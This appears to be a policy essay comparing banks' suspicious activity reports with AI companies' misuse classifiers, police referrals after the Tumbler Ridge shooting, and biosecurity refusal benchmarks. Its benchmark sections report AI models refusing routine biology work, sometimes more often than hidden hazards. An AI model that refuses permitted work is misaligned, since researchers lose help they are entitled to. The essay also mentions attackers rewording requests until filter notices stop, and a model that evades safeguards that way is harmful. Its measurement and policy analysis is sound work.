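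Matching the response to the seriousness of a miss also affects whether companies look for their own mistakes. A bank that samples cases below its alert threshold may find crimes it failed to report, and an AI company that attacks its own classifier will probably find ways past it. If each discovery could lead to a fine or take a product off the market, it is safest for the company not to look. Anthropic has so far done the opposite, inviting outside researchers to submit bypasses when Fable 5 returned and promising to tell the government about significant ones.

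## When an AI company should report a user to the police

Blocking a request or closing an account doesn't stop a user from hurting someone. If a company's staff think a user might do so, they can report the user to the police, which is the closest AI counterpart of a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR). In both cases a private company tells the state about a customer who may have done nothing wrong.

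A bank's suspicious activity report (SAR) goes into a database and may sit there for years, whereas an AI company that refers a user to the police over violence is asking them to act soon, often by visiting someone at home. Banks must report once they have reason to suspect a crime. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to call the police, and their threshold for reporting has been much higher. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 led many people to ask whether it was too high.

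### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for what a later lawsuit describes as "gun violence activity and planning." Van Dort, a law student drawing on press reports, writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its test required.

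On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to the authorities. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

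In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before staff can treat the risk as real. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town.

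OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about how the company reached its original decision. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The newest complaints allege that the public relations and policy team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part.

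The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. If the allegations are true, the people trained to apply the test thought the account met it, and the failure lay in who made the final decision, which a lower threshold wouldn't fix.

### What one missed case can show

Suppose an AI company's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone (all numbers here are invented). The company could choose one of three thresholds for reporting a user to the police.

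| Whom the company refers | Accounts referred | Future attackers referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only users who give a target, a means and a time | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| Also users who seem dangerous but leave out details | 1,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone whose account staff review | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |

With the strictest bar, people will discover after six attacks that the company had flagged the attacker but not called the police. With the middle bar, this will happen after three attacks. One such discovery therefore shows only that the company failed to report someone who went on to attack, which is true of any bar short of referring everyone.

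Moving from the strictest bar to the middle one adds 900 referrals and reaches three more attackers. If the police stop one in three of the attackers they hear about, that is 900 extra referrals for each attack prevented, which may well be worth it to prevent a school shooting. Going from the middle bar to referring everyone takes 9,000 extra referrals per prevented attack, which is much harder to defend. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show which of these is closer to its situation.

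Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was, because anyone reading the flagged conversations today already knows what the user went on to do. The reviewers had to compare those conversations with ones from other users who wrote disturbing things, most of whom presumably never hurt anyone.

For the same reason, OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that its new criteria are good. A much looser test would have caught the account too, and O'Leary doesn't say how many others the new criteria would have caught. Still, the company says it began revising the criteria months before the letter, so it apparently didn't design them around this one case.

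A single case can still show that a test is badly worded. Someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot all the details, so a test that requires a target, a means and a time will miss some attackers. Requiring imminence causes a similar problem. Eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so the reviewers may have been right that violence wasn't imminent in June. OpenAI's current policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk." If that policy covers the June account, OpenAI must now be using "imminent" much more loosely than most people do.

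OpenAI did not recognize the user when she came back with a second account, a problem separate from the bar for reporting users to the police. If it had, its staff could have reviewed her again, with newer conversations and the knowledge that she had evaded a ban. O'Leary promised better detection of users who evade bans and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

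OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process much like a bank's. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police only at the end of this process. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy doesn't describe any way to contest a referral to the police.

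On October 30 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to an arrest.

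OpenAI did claim that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over what the man typed without ChatGPT's replies.

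The case shows that a referral can lead to serious action, and if the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child. But the case can't show much about the 200, because a company will naturally pick its most striking cases. It probably isn't one of the 200 anyway, since counting back 54 days from his release puts the start of his detention around June 20, before the third quarter began.

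At this pace OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. American banks and other institutions file 4.8 million SARs a year. So few referrals, spread across many police forces, are unlikely to make police overlook the good ones, and the crying-wolf argument is not yet a strong reason to keep the number down. For now, a mistaken referral mainly harms the person the police visit.

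OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. It will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to threats and give anonymized examples. The company hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Readers won't know how selective the process is unless OpenAI also publishes the number of cases that staff reviewed and chose not to refer.

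OpenAI also has milder ways to respond. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). It is also rolling out a feature that lets ChatGPT end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. These responses can have a lower bar than a police referral because a mistake does less harm.

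Much less is known about Anthropic's practice. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's article based on press accounts, describes two referrals:

- **San Francisco, August.** A man told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.
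- **Florida, about six weeks later.** A woman wrote early on a Saturday that she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her. She was arrested and charged with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users offered innocent explanations that staff couldn't have checked from the conversation. But each had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so both would probably have met even a strict test for reporting. The cases are therefore weak evidence of where Anthropic sets its threshold for reporting users, and Brinsa found no published threshold. In San Francisco, speed may have mattered more than the threshold, because if the man had meant it, he would have had more than three days to act before the company called.

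### Who wants a lower bar, and who fears one

The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Niki Sharma then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

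The families' strongest argument is that a phone call is a very small burden compared with eight deaths. Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do eight months earlier. Outsiders also can't judge how alarming the conversations were. Sharma says OpenAI refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

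Others object more to OpenAI choosing its own reporting threshold than to the threshold it chose. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the companies profiting from these systems are also the only ones checking their safety. A legal duty to report would reduce the companies' discretion, even if the threshold stayed the same.

Privacy advocates worry about the other users whose conversations a company would read. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, compares a chatbot prompt to a search query or an email, which only a few people see. He notes that in 2021 the Canadian government proposed monitoring and rapid reporting to the police for online platforms, and that critics warned this would encourage over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. Later versions of the bill exempted private messages. Geist would rather require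 companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

The largest AI companies already scan conversations for misuse. A reporting duty would add human readers and police officers to that process, and would make it harder for a company to offer a service that doesn't scan conversations.

People may also stop confiding in chatbots. When OpenAI's practice of reporting some users became widely known in 2025, Futurism quoted a public defender who worried about lawyers using AI tools on confidential case material. It also noted that Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Someone who has violent thoughts but would never act on them may lose a place to talk about them and miss a suggestion to call a helpline.

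A police visit can frighten a person in crisis and escalate the situation, which is one reason to treat suicidal users differently. Under the rules it described in 2025, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Van Dort attributes to OpenAI a related concern about officers arriving to investigate people who may not have broken any law.

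These fears show that needless referrals do harm, which is easy to forget after a massacre, but they don't show that the present bar is right. Under the middle bar in the invented example, the police would visit 993 people who would never have attacked anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on whether the police arrive with a social worker or with guns drawn.

### What the law requires now

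According to Van Dort, OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the user, and would have broken no American one. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services from giving the government what their customers write. A company may do so, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay."

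This exception limits how far a company can lower its threshold for reporting users. If the Act applies to chatbots, as Van Dort assumes, a company that adopted the banks' "reason to suspect" standard could break the law by reporting someone who seemed worrying but not urgently dangerous. Some of the people who want earlier referrals may therefore need Congress to change the law, even if companies are willing to make those referrals.

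The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and, according to Van Dort, requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. It is less clear how this applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, does cover chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, if a user expressed an intention to hurt others, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP about content that "may signal" that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. Companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis,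 according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

The government describes these as guidelines, not a duty to report. But guidelines can come to be treated as requirements, as happened with FinCEN's 90-day rule of thumb for repeat reports. After another attack, a company that had ignored the regulator's guidelines would be in a weak position in court.

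Much angry or fictional writing "may signal" violence, so a cautious company could read the phrase as an instruction to report almost everything. The guidelines themselves will need to be much more specific.

To protect privacy, the bill leaves out private messaging and doesn't require services to search proactively for harmful content. The duty to interrupt is hard to reconcile with these limits, because a service can respond to a threat only if some system is reading the conversation. That system can be software, though, and an automatic suggestion to call a helpline intrudes much less than a report to the police.

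Parliament is still examining the bill. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he testified.

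### What the CyberTipline shows about compulsory reports

Federal law already requires American technology companies to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it on their services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and forwards reports to the police in the United States and abroad. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer, and fines rise for repeat violations.

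The law doesn't require companies to look for the material. This protects privacy, but it puts most of the legal risk on the companies that search hardest, because a company that never looks has nothing to report and can't be fined.

AI companies file these reports too. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that its count includes supplemental reports. As with SARs, the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of crimes.

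Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for violent threats. Companies would have to send the tipline content that their algorithms flag as seriously threatening, and independent experts would decide what to pass on to the police. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies with an interest in the outcome, and the experts could compare cases from several companies.

The weakness of the proposal is that the reports would start as automated alerts. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, a good classifier raised about 5,100 alerts, of which 95 were right. If companies forwarded every alert, the experts would spend nearly all their time on harmless people, and strangers would read those people's private conversations. The experts would receive far fewer reports if the duty to report began only after a company's own staff had reviewed a case.

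Threats are also harder to recognize than abuse images. A reviewer who sees an illegal image knows that the company must report it, but can't know from a violent fantasy whether its author is a novelist, an angry teenager or a future killer. A rule that requires companies to report what they know works well for images but doesn't settle whether they should report someone they only suspect is dangerous.

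### Which parts of SAR law to copy

A reporting duty would need a stated standard, and the one banks use, "reason to suspect," is too loose. It is tolerable when a report goes into a database and few people ever read it, but not when the report sends officers to someone's home. A better standard would require a credible risk of serious violence, as judged by trained staff, but not a named target or a date. It could also separate urgent cases from those that are worrying but not urgent, so that the police respond to each differently.

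It would also need a central recipient. OpenAI's warning about the Brazilian farmer passed through the FBI and a ministry, while Anthropic called a city police department directly. O'Leary promised the Canadian government direct contacts with its police, but a small AI company may not know whom to call in another country. Staff at a single office could learn how to assess these reports, and might notice that three companies had each sent a weak report about the same person. Someone would have to be on duty at night, so a database alone would not be enough. The office would also need to delete reports about people the police have cleared, so that it doesn't keep a permanent register of people who once said something alarming.

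Strict confidentiality suits AI companies less well than banks. A bank can keep a SAR secret and leave the account open, but an AI company that bans a dangerous user reveals that it has noticed something. The Tumbler Ridge attacker responded to her ban by opening another account. A duty to report could let the police ask for a short delay before a ban, provided that the model gives no dangerous help in the meantime. Permanent secrecy would do more harm than good, because people can't correct a mistaken report that they never hear about.

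If lawmakers copy the bank rules unchanged, the legal protection is the feature most likely to cause defensive filing. Federal law protects a bank that files a needless SAR but doesn't equally protect one that reasonably decides not to file. Suppose a referral costs an AI company $500 in staff time, and the company must pay $50 million whenever a user it reviewed but didn't refer attacks someone. It would save money by referring anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the invented example, even the 9,000 least worrying accounts have about a 1 in 3,000 chance, so the company would refer all 10,000.

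Lawsuits could have this effect without any new statute, if courts regularly hold AI companies liable for attacks by users they didn't report. Companies also face pressure to report less, because customers may leave a service they think reports them to the police. Keeping reports secret permanently would remove that pressure, which is another reason to avoid it.

Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance by protecting a company's good-faith decision whether to report a user, as long as trained staff reviewed the case promptly and briefly recorded their reasons. Penalties would then apply to companies that don't review serious flags, ignore their own criteria or let commercial staff overrule investigators. This resembles FinCEN's proposal to punish significant or systemic failures instead of isolated misses. The drawback is that a family could lose a lawsuit over a protected decision even though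 a call to the police might have saved someone.

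## Whether anyone learns which alerts were right

Someone who samples cases around a threshold still has to decide which were misuse. Staff can give an opinion, but to calibrate a detector properly they need outcomes, such as which customers turned out to be laundering money. Banks have filed SARs for thirty years but seldom learn the outcomes.

### What banks hear back

Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* (2013) compares a bank filing suspicious activity reports (SARs) to a baseball player who bats 500 times in a season and learns how many times he swung, but never his batting average. Occasionally someone praises a home run. Examiners didn't know the bank's success rate either, so they judged SARs on things like clear writing and properly checked boxes.

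Congress tried to fix this in 2021. It required the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on how often banks' reports contributed to warrants, arrests and convictions, and how long the reports sat before anyone used them. It also required FinCEN to tell each bank, as far as practicable, which of its SARs had proved useful.

The Justice Department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics, according to GAO. It mostly described in words how 12 agencies used the reports. The IRS's criminal investigators and the Secret Service did count some uses, but the department left their figures out. It had emailed both agencies, but neither answered, and it had no plan for following up. FinCEN had permission to open an office that would give banks more individual feedback, but no money to staff it. It does write to banks whose reports contributed to cases nominated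 for its annual awards.

The department has since surveyed its agencies on what they could record, and its second report had more statistics, so GAO closed its recommendations. The closure doesn't mean agencies now track outcomes, and GAO (2024) still found that the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies. In March 2025 the IRS's investigators announced a program, CI-FIRST, to give banks more useful feedback.

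Those investigators publish the best figures available. In fiscal 2025 they searched banks' reports in 94 percent of their cases, and nearly 80 percent of their investigations had a main subject with at least one SAR, according to the IRS. The IRS also reports a 98 percent conviction rate over three years in cases that used the reports. But because investigators search the reports in almost every case, few cases remain for comparison, so the conviction rate can't show that the reports made a difference. A bank also can't tell from these figures how many of its own SARs mattered.

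### Why investigators don't keep track

Prosecutors told GAO that one report leads to another, so they may read more than 100 for one investigation, and only some of them help. Suppose the fifth report gives an agent an address, the address leads to the fortieth report, and that report leads to bank records that a prosecutor uses in court. The case file will contain the bank records, but the department's software doesn't record which reports led to them.

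No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report, either. An agent who reads a SAR and rules out a suspect has arguably used it, even though no arrest follows. Secrecy also makes use harder to count, because prosecutors usually leave SARs out of court filings, so court records rarely show which ones helped.

Justice Department officials said tracking every report would cost too much, because someone would have to go through thousands of documents at the end of a long case. That is a good reason not to track them all, but tracking a sample would cost much less. If researchers picked 1,000 SARs at random, asked the agents who had opened them what happened next, and found that 40 of the reports had helped, the true share of helpful reports would probably be between 3 and 5 percent. The researchers would need search records from the FBI and IRS, which keep their own copies of the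 database, and would have to wait for SARs that become useful years later. An individual bank would also learn very little about its own reports from a national sample, as Bloomberg Law points out.

### What Britain and the Netherlands do differently

Britain doesn't publish comprehensive figures linking reports to convictions either, but its officials talk to banks more. Its financial intelligence unit, the counterpart of FinCEN, publishes a magazine and booklets of cases in which SARs helped, makes podcasts, and surveys the businesses that file. More than 40 financial institutions belong to a task force that meets the police weekly about live investigations. A bank in those meetings may learn whether a lead was useful while its analysts still remember the customer. By 2018 the task force had written 33 alerts about specific threats, which prompted institutions outside the group to file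 SARs.

British officials told GAO that the quality of SARs fell when they moved staff from outreach to processing reports. FATF, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, concluded in 2018 that the lack of feedback in Britain seemed to have badly damaged the relevance and value of SARs. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they come from people who read the reports. The British approach would be harder to copy in the United States, where just one of several bank regulators supervised 3,122 institutions in 2021.

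The Dutch state agency that sorts suspicious reports from merely unusual ones can consult police and tax records, so its verdict is better evidence than a bank's own decision to report. But the agency is still only judging whether something is suspicious, and it judges only what businesses reported.

### What a model learns from past filings

A bank that doesn't know the outcomes can train a model on its own past decisions, as DNB did. The process usually goes like this:

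1. The bank's rules flag some customers and ignore the rest.
2. Analysts report some of the flagged customers and dismiss the others.
3. The bank labels the reported customers suspicious and everyone else innocent.
4. Engineers train a model to predict those labels.
5. They test the model on other customers whom the bank labeled in the same way.

The model therefore learns to predict what analysts report, which isn't the same as what is criminal. If the rules miss a kind of laundering, or analysts dismiss it, the model learns to classify it as innocent. The test can't reveal the mistake, because the test labels contain it too.

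Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are laundering money (all numbers here are invented).

| What the bank did | Customers | Real launderers | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reported because the analyst was suspicious | 60 | 27 | Suspicious |
| Reported defensively | 40 | 3 | Suspicious |
| Flagged, then dismissed | 900 | 20 | Innocent |
| Never flagged | 9,000 | 50 | Innocent |

If a bank has 100 launderers among its customers and reports 100 people, only 30 of whom are launderers, a model that copies the bank's decisions exactly will get a perfect score when tested against those decisions. Its actual precision and recall are both 30 percent, because it flags 30 launderers and 70 innocent people and misses the other 70 launderers.

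Now suppose a better model also flags 100 customers, and 60 of them are launderers. The bank had reported 25 of these, dismissed 10 and never flagged 25. If the bank had reported none of the 40 innocent customers, the model would score 25 percent on the test, because only the 25 reported launderers would count as correct flags. The bank will probably choose the copy, even though the better model finds twice as many launderers as the copy does.

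Defensive filing makes the labels worse over time. Suppose another bank receives a huge fine, and nervous analysts respond by reporting 100 more restaurants, all of them honest. The bank now has 200 customers labeled suspicious, but still only 30 of them are launderers, so a model that copies the new labels has a precision of 15 percent. The model will also give the next cash-heavy restaurant a high score. An analyst who wants to dismiss that alert has to worry about explaining the score to an examiner, and may instead file a report that becomes another training label.

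A bank can mislead itself about risky countries in much the same way. According to Bloomberg Law, analysts are more likely to report an unexplained payment if it passes through a country they already consider high-risk. The bank then files more reports involving that country, which seems to confirm that it is risky. Evidence that those reports led to more investigations and prosecutions would be a much more independent check.

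Better records of dismissed alerts would help a little. Jullum and colleagues found that dismissed alerts were valuable training data, and an analyst's written reasons would let someone check whether the dismissal was sound. But the 2025 guidance that freed banks from documenting decisions not to file may leave them with less information about those cases. A bank could recover much of the benefit by asking analysts for full reasons on a small random sample of dismissed alerts.

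### What AI companies can learn from

Anthropic doesn't have to rely on past decisions the way a bank does, because its staff write rules and develop training examples from those rules. If they write a request for help with a weapon, they know the classifier should block it and can measure how many such requests it catches. But they know the right answer only for the requests they thought of.

AI companies can also learn from users, experts and paid attackers. Most of what they learn this way concerns false alarms.

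| Source | False alarms it can reveal | Misses it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Blocks that users bother to contest | Almost none |
| Complaints and ratings | Blocks that annoy users enough to report | Almost none |
| Expert review | Flagged requests that experts consider harmless | Only those among unflagged requests that experts also read |
| Paid testing | Few, because testers are trying to attack | Attacks that the testers think of |
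| Synthetic examples | Harmless requests that staff think of | Dangerous requests that staff think of |

In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5,000 and missed 5 harmful ones. If one in 50 of the wrongly blocked users complains, the company gets 100 complaints, but the attackers who got an answer have no reason to report the misses.

Suppose the company responds by loosening the classifier, which halves the false alarms but raises the misses from 5 to 20. Complaints fall from 100 to 50, so the change looks like a success. If a miss is more than about 170 times as bad as a false alarm, the change was a mistake, but no user will point that out. A company that acts on complaints also needs a way to find misses, such as paying people to attack the classifier or reviewing a sample of requests that scored just below the threshold.

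Complaints are also an imperfect measure of false alarms. An attacker can appeal a correct block, and students will usually send more complaints than virologists because there are more students.

### Two outside tests in biology

Outsiders can measure misses if they write dangerous requests themselves and see which ones a model answers. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, did this for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, which fall into three sets:

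- **Catastrophe avoidance** has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. The researchers think models should refuse these to general users.
- **Dual-use research** has 149 prompts that models should refuse to the public but could answer for verified scientists.
- **Related biology** has 144 prompts that models should always answer, including harmless questions about alarming subjects.

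The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. If a filter outside the model blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

The most useful result was that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. User complaints would probably never have revealed this gap. That topic alone accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered.

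At least one developer has started publishing its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam 64.6 percent on the prompts that models should refuse, the second-highest of 13 models. But a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. *RefusalBench* (2026), a separate test of 19 models on biology prompts, examines this problem using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100.

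Applying the same formula to BioTIER's results changes how some models compare.

| Model | Dangerous or dual-use prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | 95.0% | about 11–14% | 81–84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July) | 73.5% | about 0–2% | 72–74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 0–2% | 4–6 |

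Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more dangerous prompts than any other model, but its J score is about the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused far fewer and made almost no false alarms. J weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of false alarms, so someone more worried about misses than false alarms would still prefer Sonnet. Opus 4.8 is better than Sonnet on almost any weighting, because it refused nearly as many dangerous prompts and about half as many harmless ones.

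Safeguards also changed quickly. When the researchers retested four of the models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed. Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model. This result supports the view that better detection can reduce misses without adding false alarms. SecureBio concludes that testers need to repeat these measurements often.

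BioTIER provides less evidence about the harm to working scientists. Its harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, and it scores a refusal of a dual-use question as correct even though most people who ask one may be legitimate researchers. It also doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate, or whether it would help an attacker who could find the same information elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse.

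*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to a professional biologist's. LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, built the benchmark with American Wetware. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, most of which come with data files that the model has to analyze.

The 61 routine tasks come from published research, but many contain alarming words. One is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a step toward an antivenom. The 46 "red-team" tasks look ordinary, but their data contain a hidden hazard. One is a question about how to produce a protein, with no mention that it is a toxin. The model can discover this only by examining the attached sequence.

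The researchers tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Refusals ranged from 7 to 74 percent on routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazards, so its J was below zero. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers think filters were reacting to words in the request rather than the biology in the files.

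That is probably right, but the design exaggerates the problem. The experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs, while many routine tasks are full of them. The result shows that a careful attacker can get past a filter that stops a lot of honest work. Since real attackers may be less careful, it doesn't show that these systems block scientists more often than attackers in everyday use.

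Wintermute and colleagues hope that models can do better by reasoning about the biology, but their evidence for this is weak. When asked to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognized 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the hidden hazards, up from 13 percent. But in one combination GPT-5.5 itself, not counting the filter, refused 20 percent of routine tasks, compared with 4 percent when it was asked to do the work. Asking it to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to flag any task, hazardous or not.

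The two benchmarks' results on false alarms seem to conflict, since most models in BioTIER answered at least 98 percent of the harmless prompts. This is partly because BioSecBench-Refusal uses harder, more specialized work. Long tasks, like long sessions, also give a filter more chances to interrupt, so a model can rarely refuse single questions and still frustrate a biologist who uses it all day. Patrick Boyle, who helped write one of the benchmarks, told LatchBio that this was his daily experience in May.

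### Whether to tell the person who was flagged

Because suspicious activity reports are secret, innocent customers can't object to them, and banks lose the simplest evidence of a false alarm. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that the reports are kept secret because disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

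The September statement confirmed that banks may ask customers about their transactions. It also lets a bank discuss the dates and amounts of the deposits with the restaurant owner, and explain that it is closing the account over suspicious activity, even if the owner could guess from this that a SAR exists. If the bank has this conversation early, the owner can produce sales records before an analyst decides whether to report.

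Anthropic at first applied Fable 5's limit on help with advanced AI research secretly, then dropped the secrecy after complaints. On June 11, the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that users would see every fallback to Opus 4.8 and that programmers would also get a reason for each refusal (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). Users who thought a flag was mistaken could click thumbs-down, send feedback from the company's coding tool or file an appeal.

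Anthropic had a real reason to hide the safeguard, since attackers can reword a request until the notices stop. Without notices, attackers find it much harder to tell what gets through, so the company can aim the classifier at a narrower set of requests. ClaudeDevs called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff," but warned that keeping the visible version hard to evade would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers.

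The visible safeguard raised more false alarms, but it let users report mistakes. While the safeguard was hidden, the people it affected didn't know about it, so Anthropic's claim that it made very few errors rested on the company's own measurements. Outside testers would also have had trouble detecting it. BioSecBench-Refusal identifies blocks by the refusal notice that each company's system returns, so it could record secretly weakened answers as a lack of ability.

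## Whether knowing the customer makes alerts more accurate

Banks and AI companies rarely learn which of their alerts were right, but they can learn more about the customer before judging an alert. This matters most when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question, because their identities and past activity may be the only way to tell them apart.

### The same alert in two groups

When the restaurant owner opened an account, the bank had to collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number. It also had to learn what the business does and how it would use the account, in enough detail to judge the risk of laundering. Banks call this customer due diligence. They usually group customers by risk, based on their line of business, the countries they deal with and how long they have been customers, and watch the riskier groups more closely.

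In this invented example, a bank applies one rule to two groups of business customers. In both groups the rule flags 80 percent of launderers and 2 percent of honest customers.

| | Long-established shops | New trading companies with no staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Launderers | 10 | 50 |
| Launderers flagged | 8 | 40 |
| Honest customers flagged | about 200 | 19 |
| Precision | 4% | 68% |

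An alert multiplies the odds of laundering by 40 in either group. For a shop, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:25, so the owner is still very probably honest. For a trading company, they rise from 1:19 to about 2:1.

Suppose the bank's analysts can review only 60 of the 267 alerts. They will find about 11 launderers if they pick at random, and 40 if they start with the trading companies. The whole gain comes from facts about the customers that the rule didn't use. If the rule had already given companies a higher score for being new and having no staff, adjusting for the group as well would count those facts twice.

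Criminals can reduce this gain by joining the group the bank trusts. If 20 of the 50 launderers buy established shops instead, the bank finds only about 26 launderers with the same 60 reviews, and another 22 are among the shop alerts that nobody reads. The bank also has to guess each group's base rate, usually from its own past reports, which overrepresent the groups it already watches most closely.

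### When a bank closes the account

A bank can also use risk groups to decide which customers to drop. If it closed all 1,000 trading company accounts, it would get rid of 50 launderers and 950 honest businesses. If it closed only the 59 accounts that raised an alert, it would get rid of 40 launderers and 19 honest businesses.

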